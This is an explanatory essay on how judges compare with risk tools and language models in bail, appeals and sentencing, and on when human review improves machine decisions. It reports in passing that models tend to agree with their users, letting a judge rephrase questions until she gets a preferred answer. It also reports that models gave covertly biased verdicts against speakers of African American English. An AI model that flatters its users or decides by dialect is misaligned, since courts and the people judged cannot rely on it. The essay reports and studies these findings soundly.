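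Neither experiment measures how well judges predict. The participants lacked judicial experience and read short written profiles, so they had no private information that could have given them an advantage. The two-input formula is more relevant to courts, because it suggests that age and criminal record provide most of the predictive information in such data. A vendor selling a complicated tool should have to show that the tool predicts better than a formula anyone could calculate by hand.

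### What the simulations leave open about tools in court

The New York results do not show that the tools courts use can do the same. Kleinberg and colleagues trained their model on hundreds of thousands of cases from one city to predict the outcome that the city's judges were supposed to consider. The PSA uses the same point system in many jurisdictions, and a sentencing tool may predict an outcome that is only part of what the judge must decide.

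The judges whom the model beat already had a simple tool, a recommendation from a local nonprofit based on six questions, including whether the defendant had a phone, a local address and a full-time activity such as a job. Among felony defendants in a later year, 7 percent of those recommended for release missed court, compared with 16 percent of those not recommended. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges seemed to give this useful information only modest weight. The study therefore compared a sophisticated model with judges who had a basic checklist, and it does not show how judges would have done without any tool.

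Simplicity alone probably does not explain why many tools disappoint, since a court with good local data could get most of the gain from a standard statistical method. In the New York data, logistic regression captured roughly four-fifths of the research model's gains, though it was worse at identifying the riskiest defendants. The two methods agreed on only 31 percent of the cases they placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and defendants flagged only by the research model missed court more often than those flagged only by logistic regression.

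Many risk tools in use are no more accurate than people or have no effect on results, and one review of 19 tools used in correctional facilities rated their predictions "moderate at best". Ludwig and Mullainathan blame poor construction, arguing that many builders ignore selective labels and omitted aims and that buyers cannot tell good tools from bad ones. The argument is plausible, but both researchers also helped write the New York simulation and build the city's current tool, and Ludwig co-wrote the reanalysis of the judges' mistakes. The case for well-built models therefore rests heavily on one city's records and a small group of researchers. It would be stronger if others found similar gains elsewhere, using data that identify judges.

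The simulations also assume that the court follows the model every time, so Kleinberg and colleagues describe their figures as potential gains. The result also depends on the thresholds that turn scores into recommendations, as shown in Dane County, where the PSA recommended cash bail too often.

A court can find out which description fits its own tool. If it assigns cases at random and records which judge heard each one, researchers can take the defendants its lenient judges released, simulate jailing those with the highest risk scores, and compare the outcome with its strict judges' results. This requires no new experiment and no guesses about what jailed defendants would have done if released. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that few tools are properly evaluated before courts start using them.

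## Judges compared with language models

Appeals and sentences, unlike bail predictions, have no later outcome to check, so researchers compare a language model's rulings with the law supplied by an experimenter or with human judges' decisions. They also change a fact that should not matter and see whether the ruling changes. In one experiment about a car accident, two models in every run gave the answer that the experimenters considered legally correct, while federal judges gave it about half the time. Scholars disagree about whether such results mean the models are better judges.

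### A war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges (*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, 2016) and later on 91 law students. The case came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military leader had supplied forces that attacked civilians, and the trial court convicted him of aiding their crimes. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help toward those crimes.

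Each participant received one of four versions. An earlier ruling by the tribunal either required such proof, which supported reversing the conviction, or did not, which supported upholding it. The defendant was either remorseful or defiant, which was irrelevant to the legal question. GPT-4o decided each version 25 times. The table shows the share of each group that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report.

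| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges and GPT-4o differ sharply only in the top row. In the other rows the gap is at most 16 points, which could easily be chance with about eight judges per version.

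Sympathy alone does not explain what the judges did. They upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction 40 percent of the time when precedent was against him and 83 percent of the time when it was on his side, which makes no sense under any theory of judging. Posner and Saran suspect that the small sample is the cause. Three judges gave written reasons that contradicted their rulings, and Spamann and Klöhn corrected those answers. The corrections probably explain why the gap between the two defendants is 45 points in Spamann and Klöhn's original report and 37 in the data Posner and Saran used. The estimate is a weak basis for saying how far sympathy sways judges if changing three answers can shift it this much.

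The judges' indifference to precedent has better support. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) gave a similar appeal to 299 judges in seven countries and again found no effect of precedent.

Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning a judge who applies legal rules and disregards everything else. The table supports this only in part. When precedent supported reversal, GPT-4o still upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of its runs. Overall, its rulings agreed with the precedent 61 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent for the students and 42 percent for the judges. Upholding every conviction would have produced 50 percent agreement. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so none of them had to follow it. Posner and Saran suggest that the model may lean toward upholding because most real appeals fail.

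They also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it to consider sympathy, it often mentioned the defendant's remorse and then dismissed it. They then asked it to rule as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do, and sometimes should, look beyond the rules to fairness and consequences. It still upheld the conviction, using policy arguments to defend the rule.

The trial judgment and the precedent together ran to about 200,000 words, too long for GPT-4o, so it worked from its own summaries of them. All 100 rulings also came from one model, so they are not equivalent to rulings from 100 judges. More runs would measure that model more precisely but would not show how another model would decide. When Posner and Saran later repeated the runs with the same settings, 24 of the 100 rulings changed.

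Posner and Saran then ran the experiment 14 more times, using seven models at different settings. In 12 of these runs the results were closer to the students' than to the judges', and both exceptions came from GPT-4.1. None of the models working from summaries responded to sympathy, but models did in half of the eight runs with full documents, although in one of those the model treated the sympathetic defendant more harshly. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries had removed the subtle cues. However, those cues were in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full, so the difference may lie in the models.

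Some models that were closer to the students than to the judges were still far from both. Gemini 3 Pro's rates differed from the judges' by an average of about 60 percentage points and from the students' by 33. A model that followed precedent in every run would differ by about 58 and 35 points, so Gemini 3 Pro must have followed precedent in nearly every run, which neither group of humans did.

### A car accident under two kinds of law

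A war crimes appeal is not typical work for a judge, so in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a more ordinary dispute, which Klerman and Spamann had earlier put to 61 federal judges. A woman was severely injured in a car her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. Both friends lived in one state and the accident happened in the other, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied.

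The answer depended on where the court sat. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard, and its courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived. They also varied which friend was more sympathetic, for instance by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

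GPT-5 gave the answer the experiment treated as correct in all 200 runs, 25 for each of eight versions. The judges did so in 32 of 61 cases (52 percent), about the rate expected from random guessing.

| Court | Accident | Answer treated as correct | Judges who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Nebraska law, no cap | 7 of 8 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Kansas law, cap | 3 of 5 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska law, no cap | 16 of 25 |
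| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas law, cap | 6 of 23 |

The 52 percent figure overstates how much the judges disregarded clear law, because 48 of the 61 received a South Dakota version. Under Wyoming's firm rule, 10 of 13 judges gave the expected answer, and two of the other three invoked a public policy exception to avoid the cap. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer. Under that standard, the state where both parties live is "likely" to have the strongest connection, but a court may weigh other links, such as where the injury occurred.

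In 14 of the 26 South Dakota rulings that departed from the expected answer, the judge made a mistake that this discretion does not excuse. The judge reasoned that the friends lived in different states because the driver had moved away after the accident, but the legal test is where they lived at the time. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong rulings in an earlier run of the experiment. The judges might well have caught the error in a real case, since in the experiment they had only 50 minutes and no law clerks.

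GPT-5's perfect score shows that it can apply a supplied rule to supplied facts in one dispute. It did not have to find the relevant cases or decide whether a witness was lying. When Posner and Saran checked whether GPT-5 had learned the answers from the published experiment, it could not identify the source and sometimes attributed it to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

Of the other models given the same materials, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92 percent, GPT-4o 90 percent, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 50 percent each. GPT-4.1 had no noise because it applied the law of the friends' home state every time, which is always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming.

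### Sentencing and the judges' average

Experimenters cannot build a correct answer into a sentencing case, so they need another benchmark. Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, used the average sentence of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. Versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced the same offenders. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' sentences and were closer to the judges' average. Perry and colleagues conclude that properly instructed models may sentence more accurately than judges, but they accept that nobody knows the correct sentence.

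The lower variation is a real advantage for an offender whose sentence would otherwise depend on which judge hears the case. The accuracy claim is much weaker, because closeness to the average rewards any decision-maker who gives middling answers. If *S* is a decision-maker's sentence in a case and *μ* is the judges' average, the expected squared distance between them is

$$E[(S-\mu)^2] = (E[S]-\mu)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(S)$$

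For a judge picked at random, the first term is zero and the second is the variance among judges. For a clerk who gives the same sentence every time, the first term is the squared distance between that sentence and the judges' average, and the second is zero. The clerk therefore has a lower expected error than the randomly picked judge whenever the fixed sentence is within one standard deviation of the average.

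A model can be closer than judges are to the judges' average sentence but further from the correct one, although Perry and colleagues argue that a model closer to the average is also closer to any plausible correct sentence. Suppose the judges' sentences average 8 years with a standard deviation of 3. A clerk who writes down 6 years without opening the file misses the average by 2 years, while the judges typically miss it by 3. But if the correct sentence were 12 years, the clerk would be wrong by 6 years and the judges typically by 5, since √(4² + 3²) = 5.

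The average of judges' decisions is a good guide if their errors cancel out. A model that stays close to that average then removes noise without adding bias, much as a model of New York's bail judges outperformed the judges it copied. But if most judges are too harsh on one group, the average contains that bias, and a model scores better by reproducing it.

Two cases are also too few to show that a model responds to the facts. A more demanding test would use dozens of cases of varying seriousness to see whether sentences rise with harm and intent and stay the same when only an irrelevant detail changes.

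### Prestige, victims, race and dialect

In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) gave five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5, short cases that differed in a single detail. Some cases tested for the halo effect, in which a good impression on one point, such as prestige, affects judgments about something else. In a job discrimination case, the models made a prestigious company pay between 1.6 and 3.1 times as much as an ordinary one, compared with 3 times in Liu's benchmark for people. Changing an expert witness's university from Ohio State to Yale shifted the models' ratings of the likelihood of a death sentence by at most 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.5 points for people.

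The models were more easily swayed by victimhood than people were. They rated a student's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale if a classmate had broken her iPad, although that revealed nothing about her. People rated her about 0.5 points higher.

These comparisons are rough. The human figures come from other studies with different cases, and many of the participants were not judges. Liu averaged ten valid answers per question, which is too few when one model's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Some of the details may be legally relevant. DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor who stole from patients about a year more than a receptionist who did the same, and a court could reasonably consider the doctor's theft a worse breach of trust.

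Evidence suggests that a language model's racial bias depends on how the model learns a person's race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues had language models decide hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said. The models convicted about 69 percent of defendants who spoke African American English and 62 percent of those who spoke standard American English. Yet the more recent models in the study expressed largely favourable views when asked directly about Black people. A court that tested a model only by changing "Black" to "white" in a file could miss this bias, just as experiments that state a defendant's race may miss bias in judges.

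Names can have a similar effect. In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Haim, Salinas and Nyarko asked GPT-4 for advice about named people, such as how much to offer a seller. Its advice was least favourable when the name was common among Black women, but including a relevant number in the question removed most of the difference. The tasks were not court cases, and the models in both studies are now old. The results show which tests a court should run, but not how a current model would perform.

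### Wording and the choice of model

Several studies have found that a model's legal answers depend on how a user asks. Jonathan Choi put five legal questions to ChatGPT in 2,000 different wordings each and got conflicting answers. Posner and Saran report that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) found inconsistency even when the wording stayed the same. Some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions about which party should win, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama and colleagues (2025) tested models on the meaning of legal terms and found their answers unstable and poorly matched to people's.

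*Beyond Words* (Scher, 2026) compared GPT-4 Turbo with the federal appeals court for the western United States. In four of eight cases, the model disagreed with the court about whether a legal text was ambiguous. That is a poor result, but eight cases are very few, the model is old, and the court was not necessarily right.

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein re-examined cases in which scholars and judges had used language models to interpret contracts and statutes. They found that small changes to the model, its settings or the question could reverse the answer, a problem they call the reliability gap. They compare using models this way to running a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot.

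Supporters of the models can reply that this gap is closing. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all 25 runs of every version of the car accident case. It did so again after Posner and Saran rewrote its instructions to say that it was in an experiment and that they had deliberately chosen the parties' sympathetic traits. This is good evidence of stability where the materials favour one answer, but weaker evidence about close cases, where instability does the most harm. Posner and Saran also tried only a few wordings.

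Models would still disagree with each other even if each one were perfectly stable. On the car accident case, eight models scored from 50 to 100 percent. If courts used different models, a litigant's result would depend on the court's model, much as it now depends on the judge. Using one model in every court would solve this, but every court would then repeat any error the model made.

This also weakens the claim that models make judging more objective, which Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, call a false promise. A judge who consults a model about the meaning of a word still chooses the model and writes the question. If she dislikes the answer, she can rephrase the question until she gets another, and the final answer will look like independent evidence. Models tend to agree with their users, which makes this easier. A court could limit the problem by choosing the model and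 the wording before anyone sees an answer, and by recording every query.

### Agreement among models

Agreement among several models can be misleading evidence that they are right. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using cases from the European Court of Human Rights, although its numbers need careful interpretation. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent disputes about freedom of expression and asked it to reason through each one and predict the ruling. Three senior law students and three other models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then graded its reasoning on 22 cases against the Court's own.

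The three models and the students graded how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had handled each legal step. The models agreed with one another more than the students did, scoring 0.41 against the students' 0.09 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But each model's grades correlated only weakly with the students' average, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models were reliable graders but not valid substitutes for people, because the models' shared grading pattern differed from the human one.

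The students disagreed less than the statistic of 0.09 suggests. Their grades were within one point of each other 87 percent of the time. Because nearly all the grades were 4s and 5s, chance alone would produce a lot of agreement, and the statistic counts only agreement beyond that.

The same problem limits how well any grader could match the students. If *α* is the agreement between single graders, the average of *k* graders has a reliability of roughly

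$$R = \frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}$$

With *α* = 0.09 and *k* = 3, *R* is about 0.23. Even a perfect grader would correlate with that average at only about √0.23, or 0.48, so the best model's 0.33 is not as poor as it looks. The study gives good reason not to treat agreement among models as proof of quality, but weaker evidence that the models graded badly.

Its results on prediction are clearer. GPT-5.4 predicted the Court's ruling correctly in 77 to 82 percent of cases, depending on its instructions. The Court found a violation in 77 percent of the cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would have done about as well. How thoroughly the model reasoned was almost unrelated to whether it predicted correctly.

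In a Turkish case about a prison's refusal to pass on printed pages to an inmate, GPT-5.4 went through the standard legal steps but missed the Court's practical reason for accepting the restriction, which was that messages could be hidden among large numbers of loose printouts and checking them all would overburden the staff. The model had less information than the Court, which also had the parties' arguments.

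GPT-5.4 is the newest model whose legal reasoning any of these studies examined, and OpenAI released its successor before the project ended. Older models' specific mistakes are a poor guide to what current models get wrong. For example, GPT-4o confused the dates in the car accident case, but GPT-5 did not. The problem with benchmarks is more lasting, because even with a better model, researchers still do not know the correct sentence or the right balance of interests.

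### Partiality or justice

Posner's experiments suggest that models are heading toward applying every rule exactly as written, but he doubts that such a model would make a good judge. In a lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. Posner and Saran argue similarly in their first study that GPT-4o is probably worse than experienced judges, because it decided like students and experienced judges are better than students.

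The inference is weak. Experienced judges may be better at running a trial or assessing a witness and still be worse at applying a precedent in under an hour. A model that resembles students on one task does not necessarily resemble them in general, and Gemini 3 Pro did not resemble them on that task.

A stronger argument is that rules are incomplete and sometimes produce results nobody intended, so a judge who can depart from them prevents absurd outcomes and helps the law develop. The damages cap is an example. The judges chose the law with the cap in 31 percent of cases, although it was the expected answer in 46 percent. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation, though the sample is too small to be sure. Fourteen state supreme courts have shared that view and struck down such caps, including Kansas's own in 2019,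 soon after the judges took part in the experiment.

Formalists answer that legislatures make this choice, and that a judge who avoids a cap she dislikes takes a power the law did not give her. Parties also need to know the rules in advance, which they cannot do if the outcome depends on the sense of justice of whichever judge they draw.

Much of this dispute becomes easier if we keep partiality separate from legal error. In the war crimes appeal, the judges had to say what the prosecution must prove, and the answer has to be the same for a remorseful defendant and a defiant one. A judge who requires more proof only in the case of the man she likes is partial, however humane her motive. The same remorse could properly reduce his sentence. (Posner and Saran note that a judge might also take it as evidence of what he intended, but none of the judges gave that reason.)

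A judge who refuses to apply a damages cap to anyone may be wrong about the law, but she is not favouring a party. The judges in the car accident case fit this description. Personal sympathy made almost no difference to their decisions, since they chose the law with the cap in 10 of 30 cases when the driver was the sympathetic party and in 9 of 31 when the injured woman was. A useful test for favouritism is whether the judge would make the same exception if the parties' characters were reversed.

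She should also be willing to give the exception as her reason, so that an appeal court can correct her. The two Wyoming judges who cited public policy did this. The judges in the war crimes case discussed precedent and policy in their opinions and did not mention the defendant's character. If sympathy influenced them, an appeal court could not have found out from their opinions.

This weakens one of Posner's three objections to AI judges, that the reasons models state may not be their real ones. His other two objections are that courts belong to a network of institutions that software could not easily join, and that models learn the official account of judging from published opinions rather than how judges really decide.

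Grimmelmann and colleagues make a related objection, which they call the epistemic gap. Even a perfectly stable method may measure the wrong thing, like a survey that asks people who eat breakfast cereal how hot the sun is. They argue that an opinion deserves respect because a judge has worked from the legal sources to a conclusion, whereas a model can produce the same text without doing that work. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) goes further in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* and rejects an AI judge even if it could accurately predict a good human judge's decisions, because the predictions would rest on correlations in the wording of legal texts.

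Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, defends a limited use of language models. He has asked them whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping", on the theory that they reflect how ordinary people use the word. But in a discussion reported by Harvard Law School, he said judges should not ask ChatGPT to answer the legal question in a case. Researchers can test whether models reflect ordinary usage by comparing their answers with a survey of ordinary readers.

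A litigant might reply to Ebrahimi Afrouzi that a correct ruling is worth more than a sincere mistake. This reply is strongest where the law gives a definite answer, as Wyoming's did. Three of 13 judges departed from that answer, while GPT-5 never did. The reply is much weaker under a standard like South Dakota's, which requires the court to weigh connections without fixed weights. A perfect score there shows only that the model chose the answer the experimenters intended.

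## How a human and a machine together can beat either alone

A judge who can reject a machine's recommendation will correct some of its errors and spoil some of its right answers. Review improves accuracy only if the corrections outnumber the spoiled answers. Suppose the machine errs in a share *e* of cases, and the judge corrects a share *c* of those errors and spoils a share *s* of the right answers. Review then changes accuracy by

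$$c\,e - s\,(1-e)$$

The table works through 1,000 cases for a judge who corrects 40 percent of the machine's errors.

| | Machine errs in 20% of cases | Machine errs in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors | 200 | 50 |
| Errors the judge corrects | 80 | 20 |
| Right answers from the machine | 800 | 950 |
| Review pays only if the judge spoils fewer than | 10% of right answers | 2.1% of right answers |

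The better machine makes fewer errors for a reviewer to correct and gives more right answers that a reviewer could overturn, so its reviewer has to be more selective. A judge who changes 5 percent of right answers to wrong ones adds 40 correct decisions with the first machine but loses about 28 with the second. Review that once helped can therefore become harmful if a court buys better software without changing how its judges review it.

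In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting a wrong answer always produces the right one, and rejecting a right answer always produces a wrong one. If both kinds of error cost the same, overrides help only if more than half of them hit machine errors. (The required share is higher for a sentence or an award, because a judge can replace one wrong figure with another.)

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a version of this rule and applies it to seven medical studies. In each study, doctors made their own diagnosis, received the machine's, and then made a final decision. The last column of the table below is calculated from the paper's counts.

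| Task | Doctors alone | Machine alone | Together | Overrides that hit machine errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 45% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 48% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 60% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 74% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 69% |

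The radiologists who read knee scans corrected two-thirds of the machine's errors but still did worse than the machine, because they also changed 20 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. The doctors who assessed colorectal lesions did better than the machine. They corrected only 42 percent of its errors, but they changed less than 6 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. A court that counts only the errors its judges catch will miss how many right answers they change to wrong ones.

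Doctors and machine together beat either alone only in the three studies where doctors alone were at least slightly better than the machine. In the other four, counts from Campagner and colleagues suggest that doctors overrode the machine too often, at least in these experiments, most of which used simulated machines. Doctors whose first diagnosis was right rarely gave it up for the machine's wrong one. Far more often, they kept a wrong diagnosis when the machine had the right one. Campagner and colleagues explain these four studies differently, as a "dominance trap", and suggest that a strong machine discourages people from correcting it.

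Complementarity requires the human and machine together to be more accurate than either alone. If the judge is more accurate than the machine, whether the combination improves on her accuracy depends on whether the machine is usually right when she gives up her own view for its answer.

### When one error costs more than the other

Jailing someone who would have come to court and releasing someone who then misses a hearing are both errors, but few people would weigh them equally. Let *D* be the cost of a wrongful detention and *M* the cost of a missed hearing. Detaining a defendant with a probability *r* of missing court does less expected harm than release only if

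$$r > \frac{D}{D+M}$$

If a wrongful detention and a missed hearing are equally bad, a judge's overrides improve on the recommendations only when more than 50 percent of them are right. If a wrongful detention is four times as bad, more than 80 of every 100 people she jails against a recommendation to release must be people who would have missed court, but only a little over 20 of every 100 she releases against a recommendation to detain need to come back.

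Overrides can therefore reduce accuracy and still do good. Suppose 30 of those 100 released defendants return to court and 70 do not. The judge has added 40 errors, but if a missed hearing counts as one unit of harm, she has caused 70 units and avoided 120 from detention. Most overrides in the Dane County experiment were lenient, so whether they did more good than harm depends heavily on how the harm of detention compares with that of a missed hearing.

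If a tool's threshold already reflects how the court weighs the two kinds of error, a judge can improve on the tool's recommendations only if she has information the tool lacks. If the threshold is wrong, she can improve on them by overriding a whole class of recommendations, without any extra information about the defendants, though changing the threshold would be simpler.

### Where the gain comes from

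A judge can improve on a machine's prediction by using information the machine lacks. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, learning that someone has broken a leg makes an otherwise reliable prediction about their habits worthless. But much of what a judge knows is also in the machine's data, so a judge who adjusts the prediction risks counting the same information twice.

Suppose 20 percent of defendants miss court, which is odds of 1 to 4. A bad record triples the odds to 3 to 4, or 43 percent. The tool uses the record and reports 43 percent. The judge reads the same record, treats the score as separate evidence and triples the odds again, to 9 to 4, or 69 percent. If she jails defendants whose risk is above 50 percent, she jails this one, though she would have released them based on either the record or the score alone.

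*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who make this mistake. If the person and the machine share little evidence, even a weak machine helps. With more overlap, a weak machine makes the person's decisions worse, and only a strong one improves them. With very high overlap, the decision should go to whichever of the two is better alone. If the machine keeps improving but people never get better at using it, it eventually does best alone at every level of overlap. This result is theoretical, but the overlap could be large in court, especially when a language model and a judge read the same file.

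Gains also require that the two make different mistakes. Nobody who merely chooses between the judge's answer and the machine's can be right when both are wrong, so the highest possible accuracy is

$$1 - P(\text{both wrong})$$

A judge might err in 30 percent of cases and a tool in 20 percent. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 6 percent of cases, so together they can be right in at most 94 percent. If the judge also errs wherever the tool does, they can be right in at most 80 percent, which the tool achieves alone. A model trained to imitate past rulings may come close to the second situation, because it learns the errors that judges share.

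A human and a machine together can reach their highest possible accuracy only if the person deciding knows which of them to trust in each case. In the knee-scan study, the doctor, the machine or both had the right answer about 95 percent of the time, but the final decisions were right only 77 percent of the time because the doctors could not always tell which answer to use.

### Three ways to divide the work

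Courts usually have a human review every recommendation. A court could instead let the machine decide clear cases and pass uncertain ones to a human, or have both make estimates and combine them with a formula.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested versions of all three. They paid members of the American public to judge whether factual statements were true, with help from GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each one was.

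| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People decide every case and see the machine's estimate | 72.3% |
| Machine alone | 73.3% |
| Machine decides clear cases, people decide the rest | 74.9% |
| Formula combines both estimates | 75.3% |

The machine referred a statement to people when it put the probability of truth between about 33 and 69 percent. People did better than the machine on these statements and worse on those where it was confident, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29 percent were true. Hiding the machine's estimate on the uncertain statements barely reduced accuracy, which was still 74.7 percent, so nearly all the benefit came from sending each case to the right decision-maker. An earlier study of radiologists reached a similar conclusion. According to its abstract, quoted in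 Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), unless radiologists stop misusing the machine's predictions, most cases should go to a human or to a machine, and few to a human with a machine's help.

A 2026 revision of the fact-checking study estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, would get 86.4 percent of cases right on its own. Human review of every case would lower this to 83.0 percent, while sending people only the 14 percent of cases where they do better would raise it to just 86.7 percent. The estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. People may have even less room to improve on the model than these figures suggest, because when Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of its apparent errors, 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous answer key.

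A machine that refers only uncertain cases to a human would never refer a broken-leg case, in which it is very confident about a defendant because it lacks the decisive fact. This weakness matters more in court than in fact-checking. A court could reduce the problem by letting either party demand a human decision, though parties would also use that right to avoid correct recommendations they disliked.

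Another approach is to show people an algorithm's advice only when it is likely to help. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested this with 1,096 online workers, who estimated how likely real defendants were to violate the terms of their pretrial release. One group always saw an algorithm's estimate after making their own. Another group saw it only when a second model, which compared the two estimates, predicted that it would help. This happened in 37 percent of cases. On a score where 1 is perfect, people without advice got 0.72, those who always saw it got 0.77, and those who saw it selectively got 0.78. The algorithm alone got 0.80. On a second score, which penalizes large errors less, the selective group did slightly better than the algorithm.

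People also followed the advice much more closely when it appeared only sometimes. With this selective advice, they rated 23 percent of compliant defendants as likely violators, down from 38 percent with constant advice, but they missed 51 percent of violators, up from 42 percent. The change is an improvement if wrongful detention is the worse error, but it may make decisions worse otherwise.

Averaging suits decisions about amounts. If neither side's estimates lean in one direction, the expected squared error of a simple average is

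$$\frac{\sigma_H^2+\sigma_M^2+2\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_M}{4}$$

Here *σ*<sub>H</sub> and *σ*<sub>M</sub> are the typical errors of the human and the machine, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Suppose a judge's estimates of a builder's losses are typically off by $15,000 and a machine's by $10,000. If their errors are uncorrelated, the average of the two estimates is typically off by about $9,000, which is better than either alone. If the correlation is 0.5, the average is typically off by about $10,900, and the court would do better to use the machine's estimate.

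*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) describes gains from statistically combining independent human and machine judgments as well documented. But a formula for combining them needs past cases with known answers, because each side's overall accuracy does not show how much their errors overlap. It also gives the judge a reason to exaggerate. If the formula takes a simple average, a judge who wants an award of $50,000 and expects a machine estimate of $30,000 can enter $70,000. Neither the judge's reasoning nor the machine's output would justify the exact figure the formula produced, which is a serious drawback where the law requires a reasoned decision.

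### What happens on average

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone give the broadest evidence on whether such combinations work. They screened 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept those that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, which left 106 experiments with 370 comparisons, or effects. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

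The combinations beat humans alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). So the AI usually helped people, but on average, letting the better of the two decide alone would have been more accurate. The 0.64 figure may be inflated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies were more likely to be published if they showed AI helping people.

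The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both by 0.46 where humans were better alone, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better alone. Two tasks from a single study illustrate this. The AI alone was right 73 percent of the time in both. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time and the combination 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time and the combination 69 percent, which was worse than the AI alone. Since the AI's error rate *e* was the same in both tasks, the difference came from how many of its errors people corrected and how many of its right answers they changed to wrong ones.

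Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This is plausible, but the split is a correlation across very different experiments. For bail, the split suggests that human review would probably have reduced the gains from the New York research model, which outperformed judges, and might help with a weaker tool. But a human who outperforms the tool does not guarantee a gain. The Dane County judge did better alone than the PSA would have, yet receiving the PSA's recommendations barely changed the judge's error rate.

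This evidence has several limits when applied to law. Many participants were students or online workers, and most of the tasks had a known right answer, which sentencing lacks. Most experiments also counted all errors equally, but Vaccaro and colleagues name bail as a setting where including a human might be worthwhile despite lower average accuracy, if the human prevents rare but very harmful errors. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular court. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the overall loss disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023.

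Newer evidence does not show the problem fading. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for and analyse experiments with generative AI, which includes language models. The agents found 1,955 effects in 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again beat humans alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 effects, because most experiments never measured the AI alone, and it falls to 0.20 without the outliers. Results were better in experiments where the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments also differed in other ways, so dividing the work may not have been the cause.

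In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone, and they improved even on questions the model could not solve by itself. A person who talks a problem through with a model can reach an answer that neither had at the start. A judge who only approves or rejects a finished recommendation is less likely to do so.

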